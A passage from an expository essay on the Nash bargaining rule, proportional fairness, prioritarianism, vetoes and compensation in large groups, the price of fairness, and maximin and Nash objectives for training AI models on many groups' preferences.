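Let g₁, …, gₙ be the gains at the Nash outcome and h₁, …, hₙ the gains at any other feasible outcome. The parties can hold a lottery that selects the other outcome with a small probability ε and the Nash outcome otherwise. This changes party i's gain by ε(hᵢ − gᵢ), so the sum of logarithms changes by about ε times

(h₁ − g₁)/g₁ + (h₂ − g₂)/g₂ + … + (hₙ − gₙ)/gₙ.

If this expression were positive, a small enough ε would raise the sum of logarithms above its maximum, so the expression must be zero or negative. Each term is the percentage change in one party's gain, so for any feasible alternative, the percentage changes add up to zero or less. This condition is called proportional fairness. In units where every party's Nash gain is 1, it is the inequality from Nash's proof, that the gains in any feasible outcome add up to at most n.

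Conversely, if the percentage changes add up to zero or less, the alternative cannot have a larger sum of logarithms. This follows from setting z = hᵢ/gᵢ in the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, which holds for every positive z, and adding over the parties.

When the parties choose a lottery over a fixed list of options, they only need to check the options themselves. For each one, the sum of hᵢ/gᵢ over all parties must not exceed n. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* has an example with five people who share a radio. One likes only station a, another likes only station b, and the other three like c and d, d and e, and c and e, respectively. Each person's gain is the share of time the radio plays a station he or she likes. The Nash rule gives every station a fifth of the time, so the first two people get 1/5 each and the others get 2/5 each. Playing only station a would give its one supporter 5 times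 as much, and playing only station c would give each of its two supporters 2.5 times as much. The sum is 5 for every station, so the condition holds.

The egalitarian rule instead plays a and b more often, so that everyone gets 2/7. The total for station c is then 7, which is too high. Moulin thinks this rule is too generous to the two people who like only one station, because the other three deserve some reward for their flexibility. If each listener stood for 200,000 people with the same tastes, the Nash shares would stay the same and five sums would still suffice to check them.

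Engineers use the same condition to share capacity in communication networks. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied algorithms that generalise a scheme in which senders raise their rates steadily and cut them by a fixed proportion during congestion. They showed that the algorithms are stable around a proportionally fair optimum. Such an optimum can leave some users with very little. If one route crosses 999 links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one local route, the long route gets 1/1,000 and each local route gets 999/1,000. This matches the two-camp example with one party against 999.

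The Nash outcome in that example also only barely satisfies proportional fairness. With 999,999 supporters of A and one of B, the Nash rule selects A with probability 0.999999. Selecting A with certainty would raise each A supporter's gain by about 0.0001% and reduce the B supporter's by 100%. Summed over all the parties, these percentage changes come to exactly zero. The Nash rule still rejects the change, but only because the logarithm of the B supporter's gain would fall to minus infinity.

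### The prioritarian reading

Since the weight 1/gᵢ falls as the gain rises, a benefit counts for more the less its recipient has gained. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) brought a similar idea about wellbeing, called prioritarianism, to prominence in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by a sum f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ), where wᵢ is a person's lifetime wellbeing and f is a function, such as the logarithm, that always increases but becomes less and less steep.

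Economists reached the logarithmic version earlier. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed the Nash social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by the product of people's gains over a reference state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody. A person's gain from such a state is close to an overall measure of how well their life goes, so the prioritarian reading is natural. *The Nash social welfare function for a measure space of individuals* (Kaneko 1981) extended the approach to populations that can be continuous.

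As long as all gains are positive and we treat them as levels of wellbeing, the Nash rule passes three tests that the encyclopedia uses to separate prioritarianism from its rivals:

- Moving some wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without loss and so that the gap between them shrinks, is an improvement. The utilitarian rule fails this test because the total stays the same.
- People who are equally well off under two outcomes do not affect the comparison.
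- Small enough changes in wellbeing never reverse a strict preference. Leximin fails this test.

The Nash rule measures gains over disagreement, and a party with a small gain may still be well off. Suppose a landowner has wellbeing of 100 under an agreement and 99 without it, while a tenant has 10 and 0. Their gains are 1 and 10, so the rule gives the landowner ten times the tenant's marginal weight. A prioritarian who could compare their wellbeing would give the tenant more weight.

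Parfit's example, adapted from Thomas Nagel, shows that the Nash rule's choice can depend on where zero is set. A parent can move to the city, where one child can get treatment for a serious illness, or to a suburb that suits the healthy child better. The healthy child's wellbeing would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's would be 10 and 9. The utilitarian total favours the suburb by 34 to 30, and so does the product, by 225 to 200. But if both children would have 8 without an agreement, their gains are 12 and 2 in the city and 17 and 1 in the suburb. The products are then 24 and 17, so the Nash rule chooses the city. It switches from the suburb to the city when the children's shared disagreement level passes 6.25.

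Placing the zero at the worst possible life would settle the matter, but Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, doubts that there is one, because for any life it seems possible to imagine a much worse one. Placing it at the worst available option has strange effects. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either benefit each of them by 1 or benefit Bob alone by 3. With the zero at the worst level on offer, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the product favours helping both. Now add an option that makes both of them worse off by 100. The zero falls, the outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the product favours helping Bob alone, although nobody would want the new option. (Nebel uses the square root instead of the logarithm, with the same reversal.)

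If disagreement becomes worse for everyone by the same large amount, all marginal weights become nearly equal, and the Nash rule comes close to the utilitarian rule.

The Nash rule also differs from prioritarianism in that it doesn't depend on the units of utility. Multiplying all of party i's utilities by 10 adds the constant log 10 to the sum, which doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. The party's marginal weight falls to a tenth, but every benefit to it is ten times as large in the new units. So the Nash rule can treat 1% of one party's gain as equal to 1% of another's without comparing what they are worth. Prioritarianism requires that comparison, since it gives priority to people who are worse off than others. Moulin distinguishes the three main rules by what they ignore: the utilitarian rule ignores where each person's zero lies, the Nash rule ignores each person's units, and leximin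 ignores everything except who is better off than whom.

### One large loss against many small gains

To see how much protection the marginal weights provide, suppose that utilities are comparable and that everyone has a gain of 1. A proposal would cut one party's gain to a millionth and raise everyone else's equally. It passes under the Nash rule if the others' gains rise enough to keep the product above 1. The cut lowers the sum of natural logarithms by 13.8, so with a million parties, each of the other 999,999 needs a rise of 13.8/999,999, or about 0.0014%.

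The table gives the gain each of the others must reach. It includes the rule that minimises the sum of reciprocals, 1/g₁ + … + 1/gₙ, which is the r = −1 member of Lensberg's family of sums.

| Rule | 3 parties | 100 parties | 1,000,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.000001 |
| Nash | 1,000 | 1.15 | 1.000014 |
| Sum of reciprocals | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

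With three parties, the trade is very hard to justify under the Nash rule, because the other two would each need a thousand times their original gain. With a million parties, each of the others would need a rise only about 14 times as large as under the utilitarian rule, and both rises are tiny.

The sum of reciprocals starts at n. After the cut, the losing party alone contributes a million, so with a million parties or fewer, no rise for the others can bring the sum back below n. This protection also weakens as the group grows. With ten million parties, a rise of about 11% for each of the others is enough, and with eight billion, about 0.0125% is enough.

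More inequality-averse rules protect smaller shares of a party's gain in the same way. Under a rule that minimises the sum of 1/gᵢ^q for some positive q, no benefit to the others can justify halving one party's gain if 2^q is at least n. This means q must be at least about 1.6 for three parties, 20 for a million and 33 for eight billion. A value of q that protects everyone on a small committee can therefore give a single citizen almost no protection in a national decision.

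The logarithm rules out a gain of zero because it falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, but it falls slowly. With a million parties, a further increase of only 0.0007% in each of the other parties' gains offsets cutting the losing party's gain by another factor of 1,000, to a billionth. In a continuous population, no single person has any weight, so even a gain of zero for one person does not change the total.

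These figures assume that everyone knows who will lose. If each of a million parties instead faces a one-in-a-million chance of being the loser, each party's expected gain falls by only about a millionth. A 0.0001% rise in each party's gain makes up for that, as it does under the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule gives extra weight to people whom a decision is known to harm, such as the residents next to a plant, but not to the unknown victims of a risk that everyone shares equally. Prioritarians disagree about whether priority should depend on people's prospects or on how their lives turn out.

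### Should small benefits add up?

Any rule that maximises a sum of f(gᵢ) accepts such trades when the group is large enough. Cutting one party's gain from 1 to some positive ε lowers the sum by a fixed amount, f(1) − f(ε). Giving N others a small benefit δ raises it by N[f(1 + δ) − f(1)], which exceeds that amount once N is large enough. If each of the others gains 1%, it takes 100 of them to outweigh a cut to a millionth under the utilitarian rule, 1,389 under the Nash rule and about 101 million under the sum of reciprocals. Lensberg proved that any rule satisfying efficiency, continuity and consistency maximises a sum of this kind. Someone who believes that no number of tiny benefits can justify ruining one person therefore has to give up one of these three properties.

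T. M. Scanlon defended that belief in 1998 with the example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match for 15 minutes. The viewers' total enjoyment is large, but no one experiences that total. Scanlon holds that we must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his.

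If disagreement would leave Jones trapped and the screens dark, the problem has the same form as the two camps, and with 999,999 viewers the Nash rule gives Jones only a one-in-a-million chance of immediate rescue. Making the shocks more painful does not improve his chance, because that only changes the units of his utility. If he is instead entitled to rescue unless he agrees otherwise, his veto protects him completely. In a safety specification, too, a person facing a serious harm is protected much more by a disagreement point without that harm than by the marginal weights.

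The case for adding up small benefits is strongest when similar decisions recur. Suppose there are a million decisions like the one in the table, each taking almost 1 unit from a different party and giving each other party 0.0000138 units. If utilities add up across decisions, each party loses about 1 unit once and gains about 13.8 units from the rest. Refusing all of these trades would leave everyone almost 13 units worse off. An opponent can reply that this justifies the series, since everyone benefits from it, but doesn't justify a single decision or a series in which the same people always lose.

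Alastair Norcross gave a different argument in 1997. If enough slightly lesser harms are together worse than one death, and the same holds at each further step down to a headache, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Alex Voorhoeve suggested in 2014 that a claim should count only if it is large enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many broken legs might then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. This view matches many people's judgements, but its rankings of pairs of options can form a cycle, which cannot happen under a rule that maximises a sum.

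Moulin thinks the answer depends on what utility measures. In a town along a single road, it is reasonable to place a swimming pool where it minimises total travel, even if a remote resident ends up far from it. A police station meets a basic need, so the midpoint between the two residents who live farthest apart is more appealing. But Moulin also finds it compelling to send help to the fullest of five sinking boats, although survival is the most basic need. Each person in the boats has equally much to lose, so the choice doesn't involve small benefits outweighing a large loss.

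A threshold is another way to protect needs. The encyclopedia describes views that add up wellbeing separately below and above some level, and give absolute priority to people below it. These views are discontinuous, since a tiny loss that takes one person below the threshold can outweigh large benefits to any number of people above it.

The parties could also set a floor on each party's gain and apply the Nash rule to the feasible outcomes that meet it. Expressing the floor as a fraction of each party's ideal gain avoids comparing utilities between parties. In the two-camp example with a million parties, a floor of 10% gives the lone supporter of B a one-in-ten chance instead of one in a million, while each of the other 999,999 parties loses about a tenth of its gain. No lottery in this example can satisfy a floor above 50%.

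## How much one hard-to-satisfy party can cost the rest

Critics often complain that the Nash rule lets whoever gains least control the outcome, because a party's marginal weight grows without limit as its gain shrinks. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies how to allocate resources while protecting personal data, gives this as a reason to maximise a plain sum instead, since one person with a welfare of 0 makes both the Nash and the egalitarian objective 0, regardless of everyone else's welfare.

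If lotteries are available, a party that can gain only a little barely reduces what the rest of a large group gets under the Nash rule, but reduces it far more under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. Under the Nash rule, one party greatly reduces what the others get only if the group cannot use lotteries or if the others want something that would harm that party.

### A party that can gain only a little

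Suppose n parties choose between two options, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Option A gives everyone 1 except party j, who gets 0. Option C gives everyone 0.01. If a lottery selects C with probability q and A otherwise, party j's expected gain is 0.01q and each other party's is 1 − 0.99q.

The Nash rule maximises log(0.01q) + (n − 1) log(1 − 0.99q). The slope is zero where 1/q = 0.99(n − 1)/(1 − 0.99q), which gives q = 1/(0.99n). Each of the others then gets

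1 − 0.99q = 1 − 1/n.

With a million parties, party j makes each of the others lose a millionth of what they would get under A. If the group split its time between A and C instead of holding a lottery, C would apply for about 32 seconds a year.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain, which is 0.01 for party j and 1 for everyone else. This requires q = 1 − 0.99q, so q is 1/1.99, or about 0.503, and the others lose almost half. The egalitarian rule gives every party the same gain, which requires 0.01q = 1 − 0.99q. This holds only at q = 1, where everyone gets 0.01 and the others lose 99%. Neither result depends on n. Leximin gives the same result as the egalitarian rule, and Imai's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same result as the original, because every lottery between A and C is already Pareto optimal.

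At the Nash outcome, party j's gain is about 0.00000001, so its marginal weight is about 99 million, which is 99 times the combined weight of the other 999,999 parties. But any increase in q takes 0.99 from each of them for every 0.01 it gives to party j, so the weighted gain to party j exactly equals the weighted loss to the others.

Proportional fairness, the condition that h₁/g₁ + … + hₙ/gₙ ≤ n for any feasible alternative to the Nash gains, turns this into a general bound. Suppose the alternative does not push party j below disagreement. Then hⱼ/gⱼ is at least 0, and the ratios for the other n − 1 parties add up to at most n. They would add up to n − 1 if nothing changed, so the others' percentage increases add up to at most 100%. On average, ignoring party j can therefore raise their gains by at most

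1/(n − 1).

The example reaches this limit exactly, since moving to A raises the others' gains from (n − 1)/n to 1. By the same argument, the limit for ignoring k parties instead of one is k/(n − k). Ignoring 10,000 parties out of a million could raise the average gain of the rest by about 1%, and ignoring half could double it.

The bound applies to the average, so the whole loss may fall on one other party. Suppose party j and one other party divide something that nobody else wants. If the rule ignored party j, the other party's gain would double and the remaining parties' gains would not change.

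Under rules that raise the lowest gain or the lowest fraction of ideal gain, the majority's loss grows quickly with the number of unusual parties. Suppose ten parties out of a million each gain only from a separate option that benefits nobody else, while the other 999,990 gain only from A. The Nash rule selects A with probability 0.99999. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives all eleven options the same probability, so each party in the majority gets one eleventh of its ideal gain.

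### The same choice without lotteries

Now suppose the group must take either A or C as it stands. The product of gains is 0 at A and 0.01ⁿ at C, so the Nash rule picks C. The others lose 99% no matter how many of them there are, so the complaint about the Nash rule is justified in this case.

Nash's axioms make this hard to avoid. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, showed that versions of them still characterise the Nash rule when every menu is finite. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, report a broader theorem by Peters and Vermeulen, and *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions* states it for finite menus. By this theorem, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance and contraction independence picks its outcomes from those that maximise a weighted Nash product, in which some weights may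 be zero. If party j's weight is positive, this product is zero at A, so the rule can choose A only if it gives party j zero weight, both here and in every other problem.

The other rules do no better. Xu and Yoshihara note that the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules may not be well defined on a finite menu, because there may be no option that gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain, or the same gain. Allowing free disposal fixes this but can waste gains. In the example, C gives the others 1% of their ideal gain, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects C and then cuts party j from 0.01 to 0.0001 to leave it with 1% as well. Maximising the lowest fraction avoids this waste but still selects C. *Nonconvex n-person bargaining* (2003) characterises a family of efficient rules of this maximin type.

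However, in a large group the Nash rule picks C only if party j gains virtually nothing from A. If A gives party j a small positive amount ε, the product at A is ε, and the rule switches to A as soon as ε exceeds 0.01ⁿ. That threshold is one millionth with three parties and 10 to the power −2,000,000 with a million, which no measurement could distinguish from zero. If party j instead loses an equally tiny amount, A violates individual rationality and is ruled out. Whether the others each gain 1 or 0.01 under the Nash rule can therefore depend on whether party j gains or loses an amount too small to measure. For groups of any size, maximising the lowest fraction picks A only if ε exceeds 0.0001, and leximin only if ε is at least 0.01.

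Programmers usually avoid the logarithm of zero in one of two ways, which have opposite effects in this example. One is to add a constant ℓ to every gain. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) calls the result smooth Nash welfare, and *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) describes earlier work that used a constant of 1. No party's marginal weight can then exceed 1/ℓ, and with ℓ = 0.01 the rule selects A even for two parties. The other is to require at least a small positive gain for every party, as the Nash solver in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) does. This excludes A.

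### A party harmed by what the others want

Suppose outcome A gives party j −99 and every other party 1, while outcome B gives party j 1 and the others 0. A lottery that selects A with probability p and B otherwise gives party j 1 − 100p and each of the others p. Party j accepts it only if p is at most 0.01. Every individually rational rule therefore gives the others at most 1% of what A would give them, however many parties there are.

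Almost all of this loss comes from the veto rather than the Nash product. The Nash rule maximises (n − 1) log p + log(1 − 100p), which gives p = (n − 1)/(100n). With a million parties, the others get 99.9999% of the most that the veto allows. The egalitarian rule sets p at 1/101 and gives them 99% of that maximum, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets it at 0.005 and gives them half. The general bound still holds, but it compares the Nash outcome only with alternatives that leave party j no worse off than disagreement, which excludes A.

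The number of parties matters because the largest individual loss is likely to be greater in a larger group. If a party would lose L from A and gain 1 from B, it accepts a lottery between them only if A's probability is at most 1/(1 + L). The party with the largest L therefore sets the limit for everyone. Suppose half of a million parties would lose from A. If their losses follow one half of a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the largest is about 4.9, and the limit is about 17%. If instead the share of these losing parties who would lose more than x is 1/x, the largest loss is typically several hundred thousand, and the limit is little more than one in a million.

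### Limiting the veto or paying for it

The table shows what several remedies do in this example with a million parties.

| Remedy | Gain of each other party | Utility of party j |
|---|---|---|
| None (Nash rule with full veto) | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Leave party j out | 1 | −99 |
| Add 100 to every gain | 1 | −99 |
| Protect party j only below −9 | 0.1 | −9 |
| Veto power in proportion to numbers | 0.999999 | −98.9999 |
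| Compensation in money | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

One could trim the calculation by leaving out the parties who gain least. Under the Nash rule, this hardly helps the others as long as those parties keep their veto, because of the bound. If they lose the veto, party j ends up at −99. Trimming helps the others much more under the rules that raise the lowest gain or fraction. In the example with A and C, leaving out party j raises the others from about 0.5 or 0.01 to 1. But trimming 0.1% of a million parties leaves a thousand people without protection, and they may be those a safety specification most needs to protect.

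Giving party j a smaller weight in a weighted Nash rule reduces the loss to the others in the example with A and C. If j has a share w of the total weight, the others lose exactly the fraction w. This doesn't carry over to leximin, because weights on the terms of Lensberg's family of sums lose their effect as the rule approaches leximin and, in the limit, only the lowest gain matters.

Adding a constant to every gain caps the weights, but it also removes the veto. If the constant is 100, party j's gain of −99 counts as 1. The rule chooses B with certainty when there are three parties, but A with certainty when there are more than about 10,100. The constant also makes the result depend on the units of utility, so choosing the constant requires comparing the parties' utilities.

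**A floor of protected rights.** Each party could have a guarantee against certain harms instead of a veto over everything. In the example, each unit of loss that party j must tolerate raises the others' limit by one percentage point. The floor probably belongs at 0 if A would poison party j's well, but it might belong at −99 if party j merely finds A offensive. With a floor of −99, the example has the same form as the two camps, and the Nash rule gives the others 0.999999.

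The utilities are the same in both stories, so someone has to decide outside the bargain which interests deserve protection. A floor set in physical terms, such as a maximum annual risk of death, at least doesn't require comparing utilities. With many parties, the floors must also be few or modest enough that one outcome can satisfy them all.

The group could set a quota and let a decision pass if, say, 99.9% of the parties consent, so that blocking it takes more than a thousand people out of a million. Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core instead lets a subgroup's blocking power grow with its size. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) defines it so that s people out of n can block an option only if they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. The disapproval veto core has the same threshold but also requires them to disapprove of the option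 they block. With ten options, one person among a million can't block any option, because they would need to prefer ten others to it and there are only nine. It takes more than 100,000 people to block even an option that they all rank last. If the menu includes every lottery between A and B, party j can block only those that select A with a probability above 0.999999.

Dong and colleagues propose a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, that gives a group of s people out of n a veto power of s/(n − s) instead of s/n, for groups of up to half the population. A group of 300,000 people out of a million has a veto power of 43% instead of 30%, and half the population can block any option it disapproves of. For a single person, the difference is negligible.

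Researchers have applied the proportional veto core to the siting of wind farms and the management of spent nuclear fuel, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026). *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses the core to select AI-written statements of what a group agrees on, because it gives guarantees to like-minded groups of every size. However, the veto core uses only rankings, so someone who would lose 99 under A has no more power to block it than someone who would lose 0.01.

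A group can also keep the veto but make it separate from an ordinary no vote. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, showed that when voters have incomplete information, majority rule with a veto for each voter is Pareto superior to the usual unanimity rules. This helps when people would otherwise vote no because they are uncertain, but party j knows that A would harm it, so it would still use the veto.

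**Compensation.** If everyone values money equally, the other 999,999 parties can make up party j's loss of 99 by paying about 0.0001 each. Splitting the whole surplus equally gives everyone 0.9999. Of the remedies in the table, only compensation leaves nobody worse off than under disagreement and still gives the others nearly all of what they want. It works only because the group is large. With three parties, the other two have only 2 to offer, so no deal is possible.

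It is hard to find out how large a party's loss is. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each party's value for a yes is private and independent of the others'. They proved that the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of parties grows. In a large group, one party's claim rarely decides the outcome, so each has reason to overstate its loss. Compensation therefore looks most promising where outsiders can verify losses, such as falling house prices near a power plant.

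### Maximin and Nash objectives in AI training

Developers face these problems when they train one AI model on the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to earn high predicted rewards. A single reward model hides disagreement. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe two equal groups that rank three responses in opposite orders. The pooled comparisons are tied, so they cannot identify the middle response as a compromise. If each group has its own reward model, both the Nash rule and maximin select the middle response.

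Their theory for the Nash rule allows only one response per prompt, without randomising, so a response that one group values at 0 has a product of 0. They add a constant to every reward to keep all values positive, and note that a different constant may lead to a different choice. Suppose each of two groups values its favourite response at 1, the middle one at 0.4 and the other group's favourite at 0. With a constant of 0.5, the product is 0.81 for the middle response and 0.75 for either favourite, so the compromise wins. With a constant of 1, the products are 1.96 and 2, so one group gets its favourite. The constant sets the disagreement point, and comparisons between responses can't be used to determine it because it cancels out of every difference in reward.

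The best-known maximin method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In principle, a tiny group with unusual preferences could determine the result for everyone. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found a different problem in practice. In their experiment with film reviews, a majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. As the minority's share of the data fell, the method served the minority worse, and the minority needed a share of about 20% to come close to parity with the majority. A small group's reward model is trained on little data, so the method may give up some of the majority's reward to satisfy preferences it has misjudged. Their remedy uses the whole dataset to learn the features that all groups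 share, and each group's own data to learn only how that group differs. It improved win rates by up to 20%.

The outcome of maximin also depends on what is measured. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) treat groups that must share one predictive model as parties to a bargain, with a simple baseline prediction as the disagreement point. When they predicted income from age in North Dakota, non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain from a better model as white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's own best model gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, which is worse than the baseline. Equalising the fraction of possible improvement each group received, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, gave both groups 57%.

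Such differences are common. In 26% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor that Han and colleagues examined, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. They prefer equal fractions to the Nash rule because the Nash rule can leave a group worse off when the model becomes more flexible. But their experiments involve only two groups. For many groups, they recommend Imai's version to avoid waste, and one unusual group could still make all the others lose half of their improvement.

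Evidence on how much the Nash objective reduces total output in practice is mixed. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trains small groups of simulated agents in games about shared resources. It compares the settings with the highest total output to those with the highest Nash welfare, calculated after adding 5 to each agent's return. In Clean Up, selecting for Nash welfare reduced the harvest only from 1,405 apples to 1,353 and raised Nash welfare from 65 to 270. In Commons Harvest, selecting for Nash welfare made the agents equal by lowering their production to that of an ordinary learning algorithm.

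A veto can also slow down training. Some methods for balancing several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, avoid any step that would make one of them worse. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that these methods often stop too early. Their own method accepts a temporary loss on one objective when the others gain enough. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by another AI model, compared with 7.03 for a method that seeks steps that improve every objective. Their convergence theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum level for any objective, which is easier to accept when the objectives are measures of quality than when they represent the interests of people who might be harmed.

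A developer can avoid the compromise when users do not need the same behaviour. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that follows instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and concentrate the training on the trade-offs that the model currently serves worst. This is also a maximin objective, but the hard cases get more training instead of determining everyone's answer. The tests covered up to three objectives, and on most tasks the model matched or outperformed methods that train several models. A developer cannot use this approach to set a limit on the risk that an AI system may impose on a whole city, because the same limit applies to everyone there.

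## How much total benefit each rule can give up

A compromise usually lowers the sum of everyone's gains, and some rules lower it much more than others. The price of fairness is the fraction of the highest attainable total that a rule forgoes:

price of fairness = (M − G)/M,

where G is the total gain under the rule and M is the highest total that any individually rational outcome provides. In the two-camp example with 999,999 supporters of A and one of B, M is 999,999. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone 1/2, so the total is 500,000 and the price is 50%. The Nash rule's price is about 0.0001%. According to *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations* (2025), the teams of Bertsimas and Caragiannis introduced the measure independently.

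### Worst cases

Suppose lotteries are available and every party's ideal gain is 1. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proved that the Nash rule then gives up at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

of the highest total, and leximin at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Parties | Largest loss, Nash | Largest loss, leximin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9996% |

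Both limits approach 100% as the number of parties grows, but leximin's does so faster. With a million parties, the Nash rule always keeps at least 0.2% of the highest total, which is 500 times the minimum for leximin.

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, derive the Nash limit from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and proportional fairness makes the argument short. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the Nash gains and h₁, …, hₙ the gains at the outcome with the highest total, M. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

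M² ≤ (h₁/g₁ + … + hₙ/gₙ) × (h₁g₁ + … + hₙgₙ).

By proportional fairness the first bracket is at most n, so h₁g₁ + … + hₙgₙ is at least M²/n. Applying proportional fairness to party i's favourite outcome shows that 1/gᵢ is at most n, so every party gets at least 1/n. The remaining part of the Nash total, (1 − h₁)g₁ + … + (1 − hₙ)gₙ, is therefore at least (n − M)/n. Adding the two parts and dividing by M gives

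G/M ≥ (M + n/M − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is smallest when M = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

A communication network reaches this limit. Suppose 100 users share ten links of capacity 1, and each user's gain is its transmission rate. Ten users have local routes, one on each link, and the other 90 have long routes that cross all ten links. The total is highest when each local route gets its whole link, which gives 10. The Nash rule gives each long route 1/100 and each local route 1/10. At these rates, taking a little from one long route frees the same amount on all ten links, and the percentage gains of the ten local routes add up to the percentage loss of the long one. The total is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, or 81% below the maximum. With a million users and 1,000 links, the Nash total is just under 2, while the maximum is 1,000.

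Such a large loss requires many parties whose gains greatly reduce the gains of others. In the earlier network with one long route and 999 local ones, the Nash rule loses only 0.1% of the total benefit, because under that rule one such party can reduce a large group's total only slightly.

The leximin limit has a similar proof. Suppose leximin can raise everyone to t before somebody gets stuck. There are then non-negative weights c₁, …, cₙ for which the weighted sum of gains is exactly 1 when everyone has t and never more than 1 at any feasible outcome. No weight exceeds 1, because each party could get a gain of 1. At the outcome with the highest total, the weighted sum of gains is at most 1, and the weighted sum of the shortfalls from 1 is at most n − M. The weights therefore add up to at most n + 1 − M, which means that t is at least 1/(n + 1 − M). Everyone gets at least t, so

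G/M ≥ n/[M(n + 1 − M)],

which is smallest at M = (n + 1)/2. This argument counts only what the parties have when the first of them gets stuck, so the same limit applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even though that rule wastes whatever the others could still gain.

In the worst network for leximin, about half the routes are local. With 50 links, 50 local routes and 49 long ones, each route gets 1/50, so the total is 1.98 when the maximum is 50.

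### Exact limits and unequal stakes

The 2011 limit on the share of total benefit the Nash rule can give up is exact only when √n is a whole number. Cao and colleagues found the exact limit for every n. It is 6.7% for two parties, rather than 8.6%, and 16.7% for three, rather than 17.9%. The difference is negligible in large groups.

Unequal ideal gains matter far more. If utility is measured in comparable units, such as money or years of life, some parties may have much more at stake than others. Cao and colleagues proved that the Nash rule's loss can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n when one party could gain far more than all the others combined. Suppose n parties share time on a machine, and one of them would earn a large sum from it while the rest would earn almost nothing. The Nash rule gives each party 1/n of the time, so the total falls to about 1/n of what the first party could have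 earned alone. The largest loss for three parties therefore rises from 17% to 67%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the time in the same way.

### Rules between the utilitarian rule and leximin

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the limits to Lensberg's family of sums, which they describe by a number α = 1 − r that measures aversion to inequality (0 for the utilitarian rule and 1 for the Nash rule). With equal ideal gains, the fraction of the highest total that a rule keeps is at least the smallest value of

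(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)

for x between 1 and n. This is the fraction the rule keeps in the network with x links, so the limit is almost exact. For large n it shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1/2, the largest loss is 18% for four parties and 98.1% for a million. With α = 2, it is 30% and 99.98%.

The 2012 paper also measures how far a rule can let the lowest gain fall below its level under leximin. In the worst case, the fraction that remains shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), so a higher α preserves more of the lowest gain but less of the total. For the Nash rule, this fraction is at least (2n − 1)/n², or roughly 2/n. The two-camp example comes very close to this bound, since the lone party gets 1/n under the Nash rule and 1/2 under leximin.

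For four parties, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest α = 2 as a reasonable balance, since it guarantees about 70% of the highest total and 68% of the highest possible minimum. For a million parties, no α guarantees more than about 0.04% of both, a level reached near α = 1.6. But the two worst cases arise in different problems, so a rule need not do badly on both measures at once.

### What the limits leave out

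A high price of fairness is a serious objection only to the extent that the sum of utilities is the right standard. In the network with 100 users, the outcome with the highest total gives everything to ten users and nothing to the other 90. The Nash outcome lowers the total by 81% but makes those 90 better off. Someone who finds the first outcome unacceptable would not count the whole reduction as a loss.

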